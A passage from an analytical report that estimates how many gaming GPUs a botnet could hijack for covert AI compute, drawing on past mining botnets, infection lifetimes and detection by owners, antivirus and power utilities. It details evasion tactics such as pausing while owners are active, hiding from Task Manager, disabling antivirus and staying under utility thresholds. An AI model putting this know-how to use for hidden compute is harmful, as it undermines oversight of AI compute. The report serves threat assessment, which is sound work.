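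Miners took advantage of this. For *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), the first study of the live network, Basu wrote a program that multiplied random numbers, and a mining pool accepted its results. The most popular mining software appears to do the same, since it contains no recognisable AI code and uses less than 4 gigabytes of memory. Basu concludes that the network produces "zero useful AI computation".

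The network still attracted a great deal of hardware. Pearl launched around March 2026, and its most popular mining software became public on 15 May. By the end of that month the network was running at 24 EH/s, or 24 × 10^18 hashes per second. An RTX 3090 manages about 75 TH/s, so:

24 × 10^18 ÷ (75 × 10^12) = 320,000 cards

Basu estimates that the network drew 112 megawatts, or 350 watts for each of 320,000 cards, which is the rated power of an RTX 3090. On paper, 320,000 RTX 3090s equal about 23,000 H100s.

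The actual number of cards was probably smaller, because many were faster than an RTX 3090. Basu sorted 8,012 workers (the machines that report to a pool) by speed. The last column below is a rough calculation from the middle of each speed range.

| Speed (TH/s) | Typical chips | Share of workers | Share of total speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | Older data-centre and mining chips | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
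| 20–75 | RTX 3060 to 3070 | 25.3% | 8% |
| 75–120 | RTX 3090, A100 | 35.4% | 23% |
| 120–180 | RTX 4080, 5070 Ti | 17.2% | 17% |
| 180–300 | RTX 4090, 5080 | 11.8% | 19% |
| 300–500 | RTX 5090 | 6.1% | 16% |
| Over 500 | H100, H200, B200 | 3.6% | 15% |

Workers in this sample averaged nearly 150 TH/s. If each worker is one card and the rest of the network is similar, Pearl had about 160,000 cards, half the headline number. But a machine with several slow cards looks like one fast card in this data, so the actual count may be between the two numbers.

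About 96% of the workers ran at the speed of a gaming card, although some in the RTX 3090's class may be A100s. They weren't necessarily in gamers' homes, since the sample consists of the 15 biggest miners in one pool, who averaged more than 500 workers each. It leaves out smaller miners, many of whom could be gamers with one card. Some miners rented their cards. On vast.ai, a GPU rental marketplace, the share of cheaper cards in use rose from 57% to 94%, and the price of an RTX 3090 nearly doubled in two weeks. Basu attributes about 740 machines there to Pearl, but doesn't estimate how much of the whole network was rented.

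Miners rushed to Pearl for the reward. At $0.76 per coin, they earned about $1.63 million a day in total, or $5 for each RTX 3090-equivalent. An owner paying 15 cents per kilowatt-hour would have spent about $1.26 of that on electricity. Someone renting the same card for 20 cents an hour would have roughly broken even. Basu did worse in a short test on rented RTX 3090s, spending $5.70 to earn coins worth 95 cents at the same coin price.

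### The fleets compared

The shares in this table are based on the central estimate of 200 million consumer GPUs in use, because there is no good public count for 2020 or 2022. Every share would be 60% higher with the low estimate of 125 million and 43% lower with the high estimate of 350 million.

| Fleet | Cards working | Share of consumer GPUs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, spring 2020 | 280,000 | 0.14% | None |
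| Ethereum, September 2022 | 20 million | 10% | Coins |
| Ethereum, single-card machines only | 600,000 | 0.3% | Coins |
| Salad, 2026 | 16,000 | 0.008% | Cash, games and gift cards |
| Pearl, May 2026 | 160,000 to 320,000 | 0.08% to 0.16% | Coins worth about $5 a day per RTX 3090 |

Even these figures slightly overstate the size of the fleets. Folding@home's count covers three days and Salad's covers one, so not every card was working at the same moment. Some of Pearl's cards are data-centre chips, which aren't part of the installed base.

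### What held the shares down, and whether a botnet escapes it

Installing the software doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle, since Folding@home gained 400,000 devices in two weeks and Salad got a million downloads. But both lacked owners who kept running it. A botnet operator doesn't need owners to stay interested, but does need them not to notice the heat and higher power bills, which volunteers knew the reason for.

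Money mattered more, since the one fleet that reached 10% paid well enough for people to buy cards in bulk, and most of its miners quit within a month of losing that income. A botnet operator has almost none of a miner's costs, because the victims buy the cards and pay for the electricity. Pearl's payout of $1.63 million a day would cover the electricity of at most 1.3 million RTX 3090s at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If more cards than that were mining, ordinary owners would lose money, but an operator using hijacked cards would still profit.

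Pearl's payout doesn't grow with the number of miners, so ten times as many cards would each earn a tenth as much. Still, the sums are large by botnet standards. At the rates Basu reports, a hijacked RTX 3060 Ti mining Pearl for eight hours a day would have brought in about $40 a month, while the botnet of 15,000 machines mentioned earlier made $1.67 per machine. A coin like this gives criminals a strong reason to look for gaming cards, but also a reason to mine with them rather than run AI models.

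The technical limits apply at least as much to a botnet. Its operator would also need servers to hand out work and collect results, and couldn't use a card while the PC is off. Salad disables a machine when the owner starts a game or another demanding program, and an operator who didn't do the same would risk being noticed. Salad can also test each card openly, unlike a botnet operator, and turn away the unreliable ones.

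A botnet with 1% of consumer GPUs would have seven times as many cards as Folding@home had at its peak, when a pandemic and worldwide publicity motivated people to join. It would also have more than three times as many cards as were estimated to be mining Ethereum in single-card machines. A botnet that large is possible, since malware doesn't need the owner's consent, but an estimate that assumes 1% needs evidence from actual infections.

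## How many GPUs past mining botnets controlled

One operator could plausibly control about 20,000 gaming cards at once. The evidence fits anything from 4,000 to 250,000, and no mining botnet on record has controlled close to 1% of the world's cards. The best-documented botnet of gaming PCs had about 14,000 machines in 2013. Other botnets were far larger, but they mined mostly on CPUs, and one of the biggest consisted mainly of servers.

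### From coins to machines

A botnet's Bitcoin income is a good guide to its computing power. The network issues new coins at a nearly constant rate, and a miner's expected share of the coins equals its share of all the guesses. So:

botnet's guesses per second = coins earned ÷ coins issued in the same period × the whole network's guesses per second

In 2013 the Bitcoin network issued about 3,600 bitcoins a day, so a botnet that earned 36 in a day had made about 1% of the guesses. The number of machines is harder to work out because their speeds varied so much. Huang and colleagues put a cheap PC without a graphics card at about 4 million guesses a second (MH/s), a typical gaming PC at 50 MH/s and the best AMD card at 500 MH/s. At those speeds, 125 cheap PCs would earn as much as one of the best AMD cards.

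The researchers collected about 2,000 mining programs and traced many of them to 10 botnets. The programs contained the account names or payment addresses that the botnets used at mining pools. Bitcoin's public ledger shows payments, and some pool operators also disclosed what they had paid to suspicious accounts. The payments totaled about 4,000 bitcoins over two years, which is a minimum because the method misses payments that it can't clearly link to a pool.

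Together, these botnets never mined more than 0.4% of a day's new bitcoins. In early June 2013 the whole Bitcoin network was making up to 149 trillion guesses a second (TH/s), according to Cryptonewz's *Exponential leap in Bitcoin hash rates* (2013). At that rate, 0.4% is about 600 billion guesses a second (GH/s). 12,000 typical gaming PCs could have supplied that, so the botnets had at most that many mining at full speed. The real number was much lower because CPUs did most of the mining.

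Few machines in the BMControl botnet appear to have mined on fast graphics cards. The botnet's software fetched its settings from a public web page with a visitor counter, which suggested that about 16,000 machines were active each day. The last mining rates before it stopped mining Bitcoin imply an average of 3.75 MH/s per machine, slightly less than a cheap PC achieves without a graphics card. If just one machine in ten had mined on a card capable of 100 MH/s, the average would have been over 13 MH/s.

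Huang and colleagues estimated the size of another botnet, Fareit, using the share of its results that reached the pool too late to count. Slower machines have a higher share of late results. Their own test PC ran at 4.6 MH/s and 24% of its results were late, compared with 34% for the botnet, so the botnet's machines were probably slower. If each ran at 4 MH/s, it would take about 12,500 machines to produce the botnet's 50 GH/s.

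FeodalCash's mining software could use graphics cards. The operation paid 238 partners to install it on PCs they had already infected, and its combined speed peaked at almost 250 GH/s. Huang and colleagues converted this into 62,500 machines by assuming 4 MH/s each. But about 5,000 typical gaming cards could have reached that peak on their own, so FeodalCash can't have had more than that running at full speed at once, however many machines it had.

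### Infections and active machines

Huang and colleagues also estimated BMControl's total infections by taking the number that one antivirus company had seen in each country and scaling it up to all the computers there. They got about 204,000 infected PCs, 13 times the number active in a day. An outside estimate for ZeroAccess, one of the largest botnets of the time, has a similar ratio, with 9 million infected PCs and a million online at once.

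These ratios suggest dividing infection counts by about ten. That may be slightly too much, since the duty cycle already accounts for PCs that are switched off. But the antivirus company's figures cover only six weeks, and churn would inflate a total collected over several years much more.

Internet addresses are an even worse measure. Many home connections change address over time, so one PC can appear as several. One pool operator told the researchers about a botnet that connected from more than 100,000 addresses but peaked at just over 100 GH/s, or about 1 MH/s per address. Another botnet had over 312,000 active addresses and earned about 170 bitcoins in three months.

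### Monero

Monero's ledger hides payments, so Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil extracted wallet addresses from the malware and used mining pools' public data services to find how much each wallet had received. From 4.5 million malware samples, they kept about a million mining programs and grouped them into 11,387 campaigns. They linked at least 4.4% of all Monero to criminal mining.

The choice of coins suggests that few campaigns focused on graphics cards. Of the 4,548 campaigns whose coin could be identified from their wallets, 2,449 used Monero and 1,535 used Bitcoin. Only 7% used Zcash (178) or Ethereum (132), the two listed coins that people most often mined on graphics cards.

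Some of the Monero campaigns may have used graphics cards too. The study's data end in early 2019, several months before Monero adopted the puzzle that makes graphics cards a poor choice. One example download address in the paper includes a folder called "gpu" and a file named after AMD. But the pools reported earnings, and the study does not estimate the number of machines from them or identify which chips did the mining.

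### The ESEA case

E-Sports Entertainment, an American company known as ESEA, ran servers for competitive matches in games such as Counter-Strike. Subscribers paid $6.95 a month and had to install a program that checked for cheating. The program gave the company full administrative access to their PCs, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint* (2013). This was an excellent starting point for an operator looking for gaming cards, since the subscribers were all PC gamers and had installed the software themselves.

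In late March 2013, as Bitcoin's price soared, ESEA co-founder Eric Thunberg and a colleague discussed mining on the graphics cards of all logged-in users. Thunberg said they tested the code on a few administrators' accounts for several days and then dropped the idea, according to PC Gamer's *ESEA release malware into public client, forcing users to farm Bitcoins*. A complaint alleges that the company's software developer ran it on customers' PCs from 12 to 30 April. The code mined on the graphics card only while the owner was away, which it detected partly from mouse movements. The developer allegedly sold the coins and put the money into a personal bank account.

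Several players had complained on ESEA's forums about antivirus warnings and overheating hardware, according to CIO's *ESEA gaming client hijacks GPUs bitcoin mining*. Then a player with the username ENJOY ESEA SHEEP found that a graphics card had been running at over 90% of capacity for two days when it should have been idle. Its temperatures were in the high 60s and low 70s, which was hot for this card, the player wrote in a post quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *PC game service admits to serving up Bitcoin mining malware* (2013).

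Thunberg first described the code as an abandoned April Fool's joke. He said a server fault had switched it on for all idle users 48 hours earlier, and that it had earned about 2 bitcoins, or $280. Players replied that their antivirus programs had been raising alarms for longer than that. A few hours later Thunberg admitted that the mining had started on 14 April and earned $3,602.21, and called the affair "way more shady than I originally thought". Another co-founder then said it had started on 13 April and earned $3,713.55, and blamed an employee. ESEA removed the code, offered subscribers a free month and promised to donate the money. Kotaku reported that some members said the mining had damaged their graphics cards.

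In November 2013 ESEA agreed to a $1 million settlement with New Jersey. It had to pay $325,000, and the rest was conditional on its behaviour over the next ten years. ESEA and Thunberg denied the allegations. The complaint mentions only "thousands" of infected computers. The Register's *Gaming co ESEA hit by $1m fine for hidden Bitcoin mining enslaver* (2013) gives the usual figure of 14,000 as the number of PCs with the ESEA software.

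### What ESEA's coins imply

Kotaku gave a price of about $130 per bitcoin, so $3,713.55 was worth about 29 bitcoins. From 14 to 30 April the network issued about 61,200. Bitcoin's difficulty setting, which the network adjusts to its total speed, implies that all miners together averaged about 65 TH/s over those 17 days. So:

29 ÷ 61,200 × 65 TH/s = 31 GH/s

31 GH/s ÷ 14,000 PCs = 2.2 MH/s per PC

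If the mining lasted only two weeks, the total rises to 37 GH/s and the average to 2.7 MH/s per PC. A faster network would also make little difference. Even at the early June rate of 149 TH/s, more than twice as high, the average would be only 5 MH/s per PC.

The average machine delivered 2.2 MH/s, about 4% of what a typical gaming PC could deliver and less than 0.5% of what the best AMD card could. A cheap processor running continuously would have delivered more.

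Limited hours probably explain most of the gap. The code mined only when a PC was on and its owner was away. At four hours a day, a 50 MH/s card would average about 8 MH/s, still nearly four times the observed figure. The rest of the gap would disappear if only about a quarter of the 14,000 PCs ever mined. That seems quite possible, because the mining code didn't necessarily run on every PC with the ESEA software, and antivirus programs may have blocked it on some.

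Thunberg's figures don't fit another possible explanation, that the code ran on only a few PCs until the server fault he described. If the last two days produced 2 of the 29 bitcoins, the botnet earned about 1.8 a day before the fault and only 1 a day after it. But Thunberg revised this account within hours, so the figure of 2 bitcoins may be wrong.

The developer could also have earned bitcoins that the company didn't find, but these can't explain much of the gap. For all 14,000 PCs to have averaged 50 MH/s, the company would have to have missed about 630 bitcoins, worth some $80,000 at the time.

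ESEA's botnet therefore did as much work as about 620 typical gaming PCs running day and night, or about 3,700 running four hours a day. It probably reached between 3,700 and 14,000 cards. The lower number already allows for the hours when owners were using their PCs or had switched them off, so multiplying it by a duty cycle of four hours in 24 gives the right total. Doing the same with 14,000 cards would overstate the botnet's power almost fourfold.

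### Large botnets that used other hardware

The Smominru botnet infected over 526,000 Windows machines, mostly servers, and earned 8,900 Monero, worth about $2.3 million, according to *Smominru Botnet Infected Over 500,000 Windows Machines* by BGD e-GOV CIRT, a Bangladeshi government cybersecurity team. The income was about $4.40 per machine.

Later data make it even less likely that many of these machines had a gaming card. The security company Guardicore got access to one of the operators' servers and examined the infections from August 2019. SecurityWeek's *Smominru Botnet Infects Thousands of Hosts Daily* reported that most of the victims were small servers with one to four processor cores, and only a little over 200 had more than eight. If one machine in a hundred had a gaming card, which is probably a generous guess, Smominru had about 5,000 cards.

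The same data show how unreliable infection counts can be. Guardicore reported 90,000 infected machines for August, but also a rate of 4,700 a day, which would total about 146,000 over the month. Smominru had infected a quarter of the machines before, and their owners had removed the malware without fixing the weakness that let it in. Counting those machines twice would explain only part of the difference.

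Estimating the size of one Monero botnet from another's earnings per machine is also risky. The pools in Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's study had paid about 734,000 Monero to criminals' wallets. At Smominru's average income per machine, earning that much would have taken an absurd 43 million machines. Monero was much easier to mine in its early years, so the same PC earned far more coins. A calculation like the one for ESEA works only with the network's speed from the weeks when the botnet earned its coins.

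Unlike Smominru, ZeroAccess consisted largely of ordinary people's PCs. CoinDesk (2013) reported 1.9 million infected machines and used an average speed of 1.5 MH/s in its estimate. At that speed, a PC would earn about 41 cents a year, according to the security company Symantec. In a talk, Wyke (2013) based his calculation on 500,000 machines at 4 MH/s. Both speeds are typical of CPUs. Many of the PCs must have had graphics cards, but nothing suggests that the botnet's operators made much use of them.

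Huang and colleagues could observe only the small part of ZeroAccess's mining that paid into a wallet they had identified. That part peaked at almost 20 GH/s in February 2013, equal to 5,000 PCs at 4 MH/s each, and had fallen below 1 GH/s by November. The 5,000 PCs are far fewer than the botnet's 1.9 million infections, partly because the researchers couldn't find every wallet and partly because the operators decided to stop mining.

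Small botnets sometimes earned much more per machine. Kaspersky's *“Mining” Botnets are Back* (2017) describes one with 4,000 machines that could bring in up to $30,000 a month, or $7.50 per machine. That is more than four times the figure for the 15,000-machine botnet that CyberScoop reported on. Another botnet, with 5,000 PCs, had earned over $200,000 in total. In December 2016, Kaspersky found at least 1,000 computers mining the newly launched Zcash, which together could have earned up to $6,000 a week.

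Graphics cards may explain some of this income, since in those years they could mine both Zcash and Monero, the coins that Kaspersky saw most often. But high coin prices could explain it too, and Kaspersky doesn't say whether the malware mined on CPUs or graphics cards. The malware came with adware (programs that show unwanted advertisements), which doesn't target gamers in particular. So the botnet of 4,000 machines may have had only several hundred gaming cards, and it can't have had many more than 4,000.

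Kaspersky's figures for individual users are much larger. Its products protected 205,000 people from mining malware in 2013, 701,000 in 2014 and 1.65 million in the first eight months of 2017. Kaspersky blocked these attacks, which came from an unknown number of criminals, so the figures show a growing interest in mining but don't measure how many PCs anyone controlled.

### Malware that reached gamers

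Criminals have long used pirated games to get into gaming PCs. Microsoft's *Download at your own risk* (2014) describes a Bitcoin miner bundled with popular games on file-sharing sites, though it doesn't estimate the number of victims. A pool operator told Huang and colleagues about a botnet that targeted gamers, apparently with a miner disguised as a game. Its main account ran at about 4 GH/s, and they estimated that the botnet had 80 to 1,000 PCs, depending on whether the graphics cards did the mining. The botnet earned 68 bitcoins, worth about $4,600.

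The largest known case is Crackonosh, which spread inside cracked copies of commercial games and mined on the CPU. The antivirus company Avast reported in 2021 that Crackonosh had infected over 222,000 PCs and earned more than $2 million in Monero, or about $9 per PC. StaryDobry, a campaign that began on 31 December 2024, also mined on the CPU and hid in installers for games such as BeamNG.drive and Garry's Mod. According to the security blog Securelist, its miner started only on PCs with at least eight CPU cores. There is no reliable public count of StaryDobry's victims.

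Crackonosh did not use graphics cards, but its spread suggests how many a similar operation could control. Most people who install a recent game have a card that can run it, and 83% of the machines on Steam have a discrete GPU. If the same share of Crackonosh's victims had one, it infected about 184,000 PCs with discrete GPUs. Based on the figures for BMControl and ZeroAccess, it would have controlled about a tenth of these, or 18,000, at any one time.

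This is the weakest step in the central estimate. Crackonosh disabled antivirus software and may have stayed on PCs longer than the botnets of 2013 did. If half of its victims were active at once, it would have controlled about 92,000 cards. But some victims probably had old PCs or used cracked versions of undemanding games, and the 222,000 infections may have been spread over a long period.

### General malware as a ceiling

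Malware unrelated to mining gives a rough upper limit on the number of GPUs. Microsoft counts about 1.4 billion active Windows devices, and about 200 million consumer GPUs are in use. If malware spreads without regard to hardware, about one infected PC in seven, or 14%, has a gaming card. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower because rates of gaming PC ownership and of unprotected PCs vary by country.

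Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit found Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data, on more than 394,000 Windows PCs between 16 March and 16 May 2025. If 14% of those PCs had a gaming card, that is about 55,000 cards. The whole Lumma business could have held at most that many in those two months, because a data thief doesn't need to keep control of a PC after copying the passwords. Lumma's developers sold it to many criminals, who each had their own victims, so any single customer would have had far fewer.

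A single group ran ZeroAccess and had a reason to keep control of its PCs. A botnet of 1.9 million PCs with today's share of gaming cards would have about 270,000 cards. Using the other estimate, of a million PCs online at once, it would have about 140,000. The estimate of 9 million infections doesn't justify a higher figure, because most of those PCs weren't available at the same time.

### Whether low pay kept mining botnets small

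Mining may have paid too little for anyone to build a large botnet of gaming cards. BMControl's income fell from about $300 a day to $30, and its operator switched to Litecoin, a coin that still suited ordinary PCs. Mining pools were another constraint. According to Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, members of criminal forums recommended keeping botnets below 2,000 machines to avoid attention, since pools may ban an account with too many machines. An operator doing AI work would not face this constraint because the work would not go through a mining pool.

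However, graphics cards earned much more than processors. At November 2013 prices, Huang and colleagues calculated that a PC with a 100 MH/s card could earn 7.8 cents a day, compared with 0.3 cents for a cheap PC without one. In a botnet of 10,000 PCs, a thousand such cards would have earned more than twice as much as all the processors. Criminals sold access to infected PCs in Asia for half a cent to one cent each, so a PC with a good card could earn back even the one-cent price in about three hours. Miners therefore had a strong incentive to use graphics cards, but FeodalCash, which could mine on them, had at most about 5,000 typical cards running at full speed.

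Other crimes gave botnet operators a much stronger reason to expand their networks than mining did. Wyke estimated that ZeroAccess could earn $90,000 to $200,000 a day from click fraud, while 500,000 of its PCs would have earned about $6,400 a day from mining at $100 per bitcoin. The operators dropped mining and kept click fraud. Wyke suggested they may have quit mining because Bitcoin was too unstable, too hard to turn into cash or too conspicuous. CoinDesk reported a Symantec researcher's guess that they feared the police could trace them through their mining server.

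Low mining income can't explain why ZeroAccess didn't grow beyond about 2 million PCs, because its operators could have used every additional PC for click fraud. Its size is therefore better evidence than any mining botnet's of how many PCs a determined operator can control. It isn't a hard limit, because security has changed since 2013 and a government might accept costs that a criminal wouldn't.

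ZeroAccess doesn't show how many cards an operator could get by choosing victims for their hardware, as in the 2026 campaign that Microsoft reported. In a botnet made up entirely of gamers, the share with a card could be 83% instead of 14%, but there are far fewer gamers to infect. To control 250,000 cards this way, an operator would need about 300,000 gaming PCs at once, more than Crackonosh is known to have infected in total.

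### Low, central and high values

The low value is based on the coins ESEA mined and is close to the upper limit for FeodalCash. The central value is slightly above the estimate for Crackonosh, to allow for an operator who looks for gaming cards. The high value is the number of gaming cards in a botnet the size of ZeroAccess at today's share of such cards, rounded down.

| | Low | Central | High |
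|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards under control at once | 4,000 | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Share of all consumer GPUs | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.125% |
| Theoretical peak in H100-equivalents | 160 | 800 | 10,000 |

These values count every consumer GPU as suitable, so they will be lower for work that needs a lot of memory. The H100-equivalents assume that an average card runs at its peak of 40 trillion FLOP/s all day.

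Malware can control thousands of gaming cards and probably tens of thousands, so the second premise holds only in a modest form. The 1% assumed in earlier examples would be 2 million cards, eight times the high value. To get that many with malware that spreads without regard to hardware, an operator would need to control 14 million PCs at once, about seven times as many as ZeroAccess had.

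## How long a hijacked card can work before someone notices

A hijacked gaming card can probably work for about four hours a day, though it could be as little as one or as many as twelve, and the infection probably lasts a few weeks. Owners and their antivirus programs are the main limit on how long the card can work. Power companies and chip registries wouldn't notice, and internet providers usually learn of an infection only when a PC contacts a control server that someone is watching.

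The total work an infected PC does for a botnet operator depends on its duty cycle (the fraction of hours it spends on the operator's work) and how many days it stays in the botnet. Running the card for longer each day gives the owner more chances to notice, which increases churn (the loss of infected machines).

### Lifetimes and the size of a botnet

A botnet that neither grows nor shrinks gains as many machines each day as it loses. If infections last 30 days on average, it loses about a thirtieth of its machines a day. So:

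machines infected at once = new infections per day × average days until loss

*The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet* (Harpaz, 2019) reports that Smominru, the mining botnet made up mostly of servers, infected about 4,700 machines a day in August 2019. At that rate, its size depended only on how long the infections lasted.

| Average lifetime | Machines infected at once |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 4,700 |
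| 7 days | 33,000 |
| 30 days | 141,000 |
| 90 days | 423,000 |

Harpaz describes the 90,000 machines as those infected during August, so the count is little help in estimating how long infections lasted. If they had all been carrying the malware at the same time, the average infection would have lasted 19 days.

Cleaning infected machines also shrinks a botnet by less than the number cleaned, because some catch the malware again, as a quarter of Smominru's victims did.

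VictoryGate, a botnet that mined Monero mainly in Peru, allows a rough estimate of actual lifetimes. The security company ESET estimated that it had infected at least 35,000 devices since May 2019. In February and March 2020, between 2,000 and 3,500 of them connected to the control servers each day, according to The Hacker News (2020). If the infections arrived evenly over about 11 months, there were 105 a day, so:

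2,000 ÷ 105 = 19 days

3,500 ÷ 105 = 33 days

The true lifetime could be shorter, because 35,000 is a minimum and more of the infections may have come towards the end. It could also be longer, because ESET was watching only some of the botnet's control addresses. VictoryGate kept processors at 90% to 99% load, which slowed the machines and could overheat them. Infections that lasted about a month despite these signs suggest that many victims are slow to react, though some of the machines belonged to public bodies and banks, where the user may not be responsible for maintaining the PC.

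*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) measured how long infections lasted in two botnets of small internet-connected devices. In Hajime, half of the infections ended within 5.6 hours, but the average was 97 hours because a minority lasted very long. In Mozi, the median was 7.3 hours and the average 41. Both botnets give a device a new identity when it restarts, which shortens the measured lifetimes, so these hours don't apply to PCs, though the gap between median and average may well apply. Estimating a botnet's size from infection lifetimes requires the average, and using Hajime's median instead would underestimate the botnet's size by a factor of 17.

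If hijacked cards last 30 days, an operator would need about 670 new gaming cards a day to keep the central estimate of 20,000. If one infected PC in seven has such a card, that takes about 4,700 new PCs a day, the rate at which Smominru infected them. An operator who infected only gamers' PCs would need about 800 a day. A job that occupied 20,000 cards for three months would use about 80,000 different cards, since the operator would have to replace the whole botnet three times.

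### A campaign that waited for owners to leave

In May 2026 Microsoft described a mining campaign aimed at people with powerful graphics cards. The operators disguised their malware as free tools that PC enthusiasts download, including a hardware monitor and a stress test for graphics cards. Victims found the fake tools through search engines, and some apparently through links in chatbots' answers. Microsoft connected more than 150 web domains to the campaign.

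The malware reported to its operators which graphics chip each PC had and whether it was a discrete card. It then mined with software made for GPUs while the PC was idle, and stopped when the owner was active or when a game or another program was using the card heavily. The operators also kept remote access to the PCs, which would let them switch to other work later. The campaign is evidence of what criminals now look for, but Microsoft gave no victim count, so we cannot infer from it how many cards they can get.

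Pausing makes an infection harder to notice, but it reduces the hours a card works for the operator, probably by more on the best cards. People who pay for a fast card generally intend to use it. They are also more likely to check its temperature, especially if they are looking for a hardware monitor. An office PC with a weak card may be on and unused for much of the day, with nobody checking it. Applying the average duty cycle of all infected PCs to the fastest cards would therefore tend to overstate their output.

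Some enthusiasts leave their PCs on overnight, which gives the operator more hours of computing. But laptops make up nearly a quarter of the central count of consumer GPUs, and most of them sleep when the owner closes the lid.

### What owners notice

A card that draws 300 watts turns all of that into heat, which its fans blow into the room. The owner is unlikely to notice while at work, but fan noise from a PC in the bedroom can wake them at night. If the malware doesn't pause during games, they also slow down or stutter. One player discovered ESEA's miner by checking a card that should have been idle.

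The electricity bill is a weaker clue. The average American home used 863 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month in 2024, or 28.4 kWh a day, according to the US Energy Information Administration, in EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. An extra 300 watts for eight hours comes to:

0.3 kW × 8 hours = 2.4 kWh a day, or about 8% of the home's use

The costs below use the average price for November 2025, 17.78 cents per kWh, as reported by Utility Dive. The 109-watt row represents the median card that mined Ethereum.

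| Extra power | Hours a day | Extra use per day | Share of an average home's use | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 watts | 8 | 0.9 kWh | 3% | $5 |
| 300 watts | 4 | 1.2 kWh | 4% | $6 |
| 300 watts | 8 | 2.4 kWh | 8% | $13 |
| 300 watts | 24 | 7.2 kWh | 25% | $39 |

Many people would look for the cause of a 25% rise, but they could easily put a rise of 4% or 8% down to the weather. The effect varies with local electricity use and prices. Californian households use an average of only 503 kWh a month and pay almost 32 cents per kWh, so the same eight hours would add about 15% to their use and $23 to the bill. In Arizona, where the average is 1,075 kWh, those hours would add 7% to use. Bills also arrive late, so a month-long infection may be over before the owner receives a bill that covers all of it.

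Malware can keep running after a victim notices a problem. Retadup, a mining botnet concentrated in Latin America, had infected more than 850,000 Windows machines by the time French police dismantled it in 2019. The five most popular videos on how to remove it had over 250,000 views combined, according to Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup*, so many victims knew something was wrong. Others thought their antivirus program was mistaken, and Avast received hundreds of complaints that it had wrongly flagged files that Retadup had created. The miner also stopped whenever someone opened Task Manager, the Windows tool that shows how busy a PC is, so an owner looking for the cause of a slowdown would see nothing unusual.

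### What antivirus programs catch

The Retadup botnet survived for at least two years even though security companies knew about it. One had published articles about it in 2017 and 2018, and Avast could already detect it before March 2019, when Avast began to monitor it closely. But an antivirus program protects only the PCs that run it. More than 85% of Retadup's victims had none other than what came with Windows, and some of the rest had switched theirs off.

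Infections on gaming PCs probably don't last as long. Most of Retadup's victims used Windows 7, and their machines had an average of 2.94 processor cores, which suggests old and cheap PCs. A PC with a recent graphics card generally runs a newer version of Windows that includes Microsoft's antivirus program. Microsoft reports that this program detected and blocked activity from the 2026 campaign. Infections from cracked games are an exception if the malware disables antivirus software, as Crackonosh did.

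Large botnets are also easier for antivirus companies to find. Once a company has a sample of the malware from one PC, it can update its program to detect that malware on all its customers' machines. If each infected PC had a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of yielding a sample, a botnet of 4,000 PCs would have a 33% chance of exposure on any given day, and one of 20,000 would have an 86% chance. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but a larger botnet is more likely to be exposed whatever the true figure is. An operator can respond by changing the malware, as Retadup's operators did repeatedly, though each change takes effort and may fail on some machines.

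### The range for duty cycle

The central value is four hours a day, based on the assumptions that an average gaming PC is on for eight hours and that its owner is using it for half of that time. Neither number comes from measurements.

The low value, one hour a day, comes from the ESEA botnet, which did as much work as about 620 typical gaming PCs running day and night. If all 14,000 PCs with the software took part, each worked for an average of 64 minutes a day. The high value, twelve hours a day, would require either that most owners leave their PCs on around the clock or that the operator keep the PCs awake and accept a greater risk of discovery.

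| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work a day | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Duty cycle | 4% | 17% | 50% |
| Average theoretical power of 20,000 cards, in H100-equivalents | 34 | 135 | 404 |

The low estimate of 4,000 cards is already based on four hours of work a day, so it should be paired with the central duty cycle, not the low one.

Running a hijacked card for more hours a day doesn't necessarily give the operator more computing in total, because the owner may notice sooner. A card that works four hours a day for 30 days delivers 120 hours, the same as one that works twelve hours a day and is noticed after ten days. Running the card less each day increases the total only if the infection lasts long enough to more than make up for the lost hours. The yield is small in both cases, since an average gaming card at 30% of its peak does in 120 hours what an H100 at 40% of its peak does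 in under four.

The third premise, that cards can work for many hours unnoticed, is therefore true over a month but not on a typical day. An operator can get a useful number of hours from each PC, but in short stretches that the owner can interrupt at any moment.

### Power companies

Electricity meters are a promising way to find hidden data centres. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines how small an AI site could be before it couldn't be told apart from ordinary customers. The smallest site it considers has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kilowatts, about 16 for the servers and the rest for cooling. An average American household draws 1.2 kilowatts, roughly a twentieth as much. Parshall concludes that such a site can't plausibly be on a home's meter, especially as it would probably need a second air conditioner running all year.

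A botnet avoids this problem by spreading the work across many homes. At the central duty cycle and 30% of peak, about 3,200 hijacked gaming cards would match 16 H100s running at 40% of peak. If each card draws an extra 300 watts while working, which is high for an average card, the botnet uses about 160 kilowatts on average. That is six times as much as the H100 site uses, but it averages only 50 watts per home.

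Utilities have looked for much smaller loads than Parshall's 26 kilowatts. For about a decade, Sacramento's municipal utility searched its 650,000 customers' records for signs of cannabis growing and sent the police more than 33,000 tips. The digital-rights group EFF, which went to court to stop the searches, says the monthly threshold fell from 7,000 kWh in 2014 to 2,800 kWh, an average of 3.8 kilowatts. The utility's analysts admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could push a home over it.

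An average household with a hijacked card running day and night at 300 watts would draw about 1.5 kilowatts, well under half the threshold. The home would need nine such cards to cross it. A threshold low enough to catch one card would flag a great many innocent households. It would also face a legal obstacle in California, where a judge ordered an end to the Sacramento programme because it violated a state privacy law, according to EFF.

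Monitoring further up the grid doesn't help either. Parshall estimates that the meters on neighbourhood power lines can be off by 6 to 18 kilowatts, at least 20 times what one hijacked card draws. Many cards switching on together on one line could cause a visible jump in load, but 20,000 hijacked cards would be only one in 10,000 of those in use, so a line serving a thousand homes would usually have none.

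Some utilities find hidden loads by comparing the power that enters a neighbourhood with the total on its customers' meters. In British Columbia, BC Hydro used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 million kWh a year, and Parshall reports that it cut the theft by over 80%. The method would not reveal a hijacked PC, because the PC's power goes through the owner's meter and the owner pays for it.

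### Chip registries

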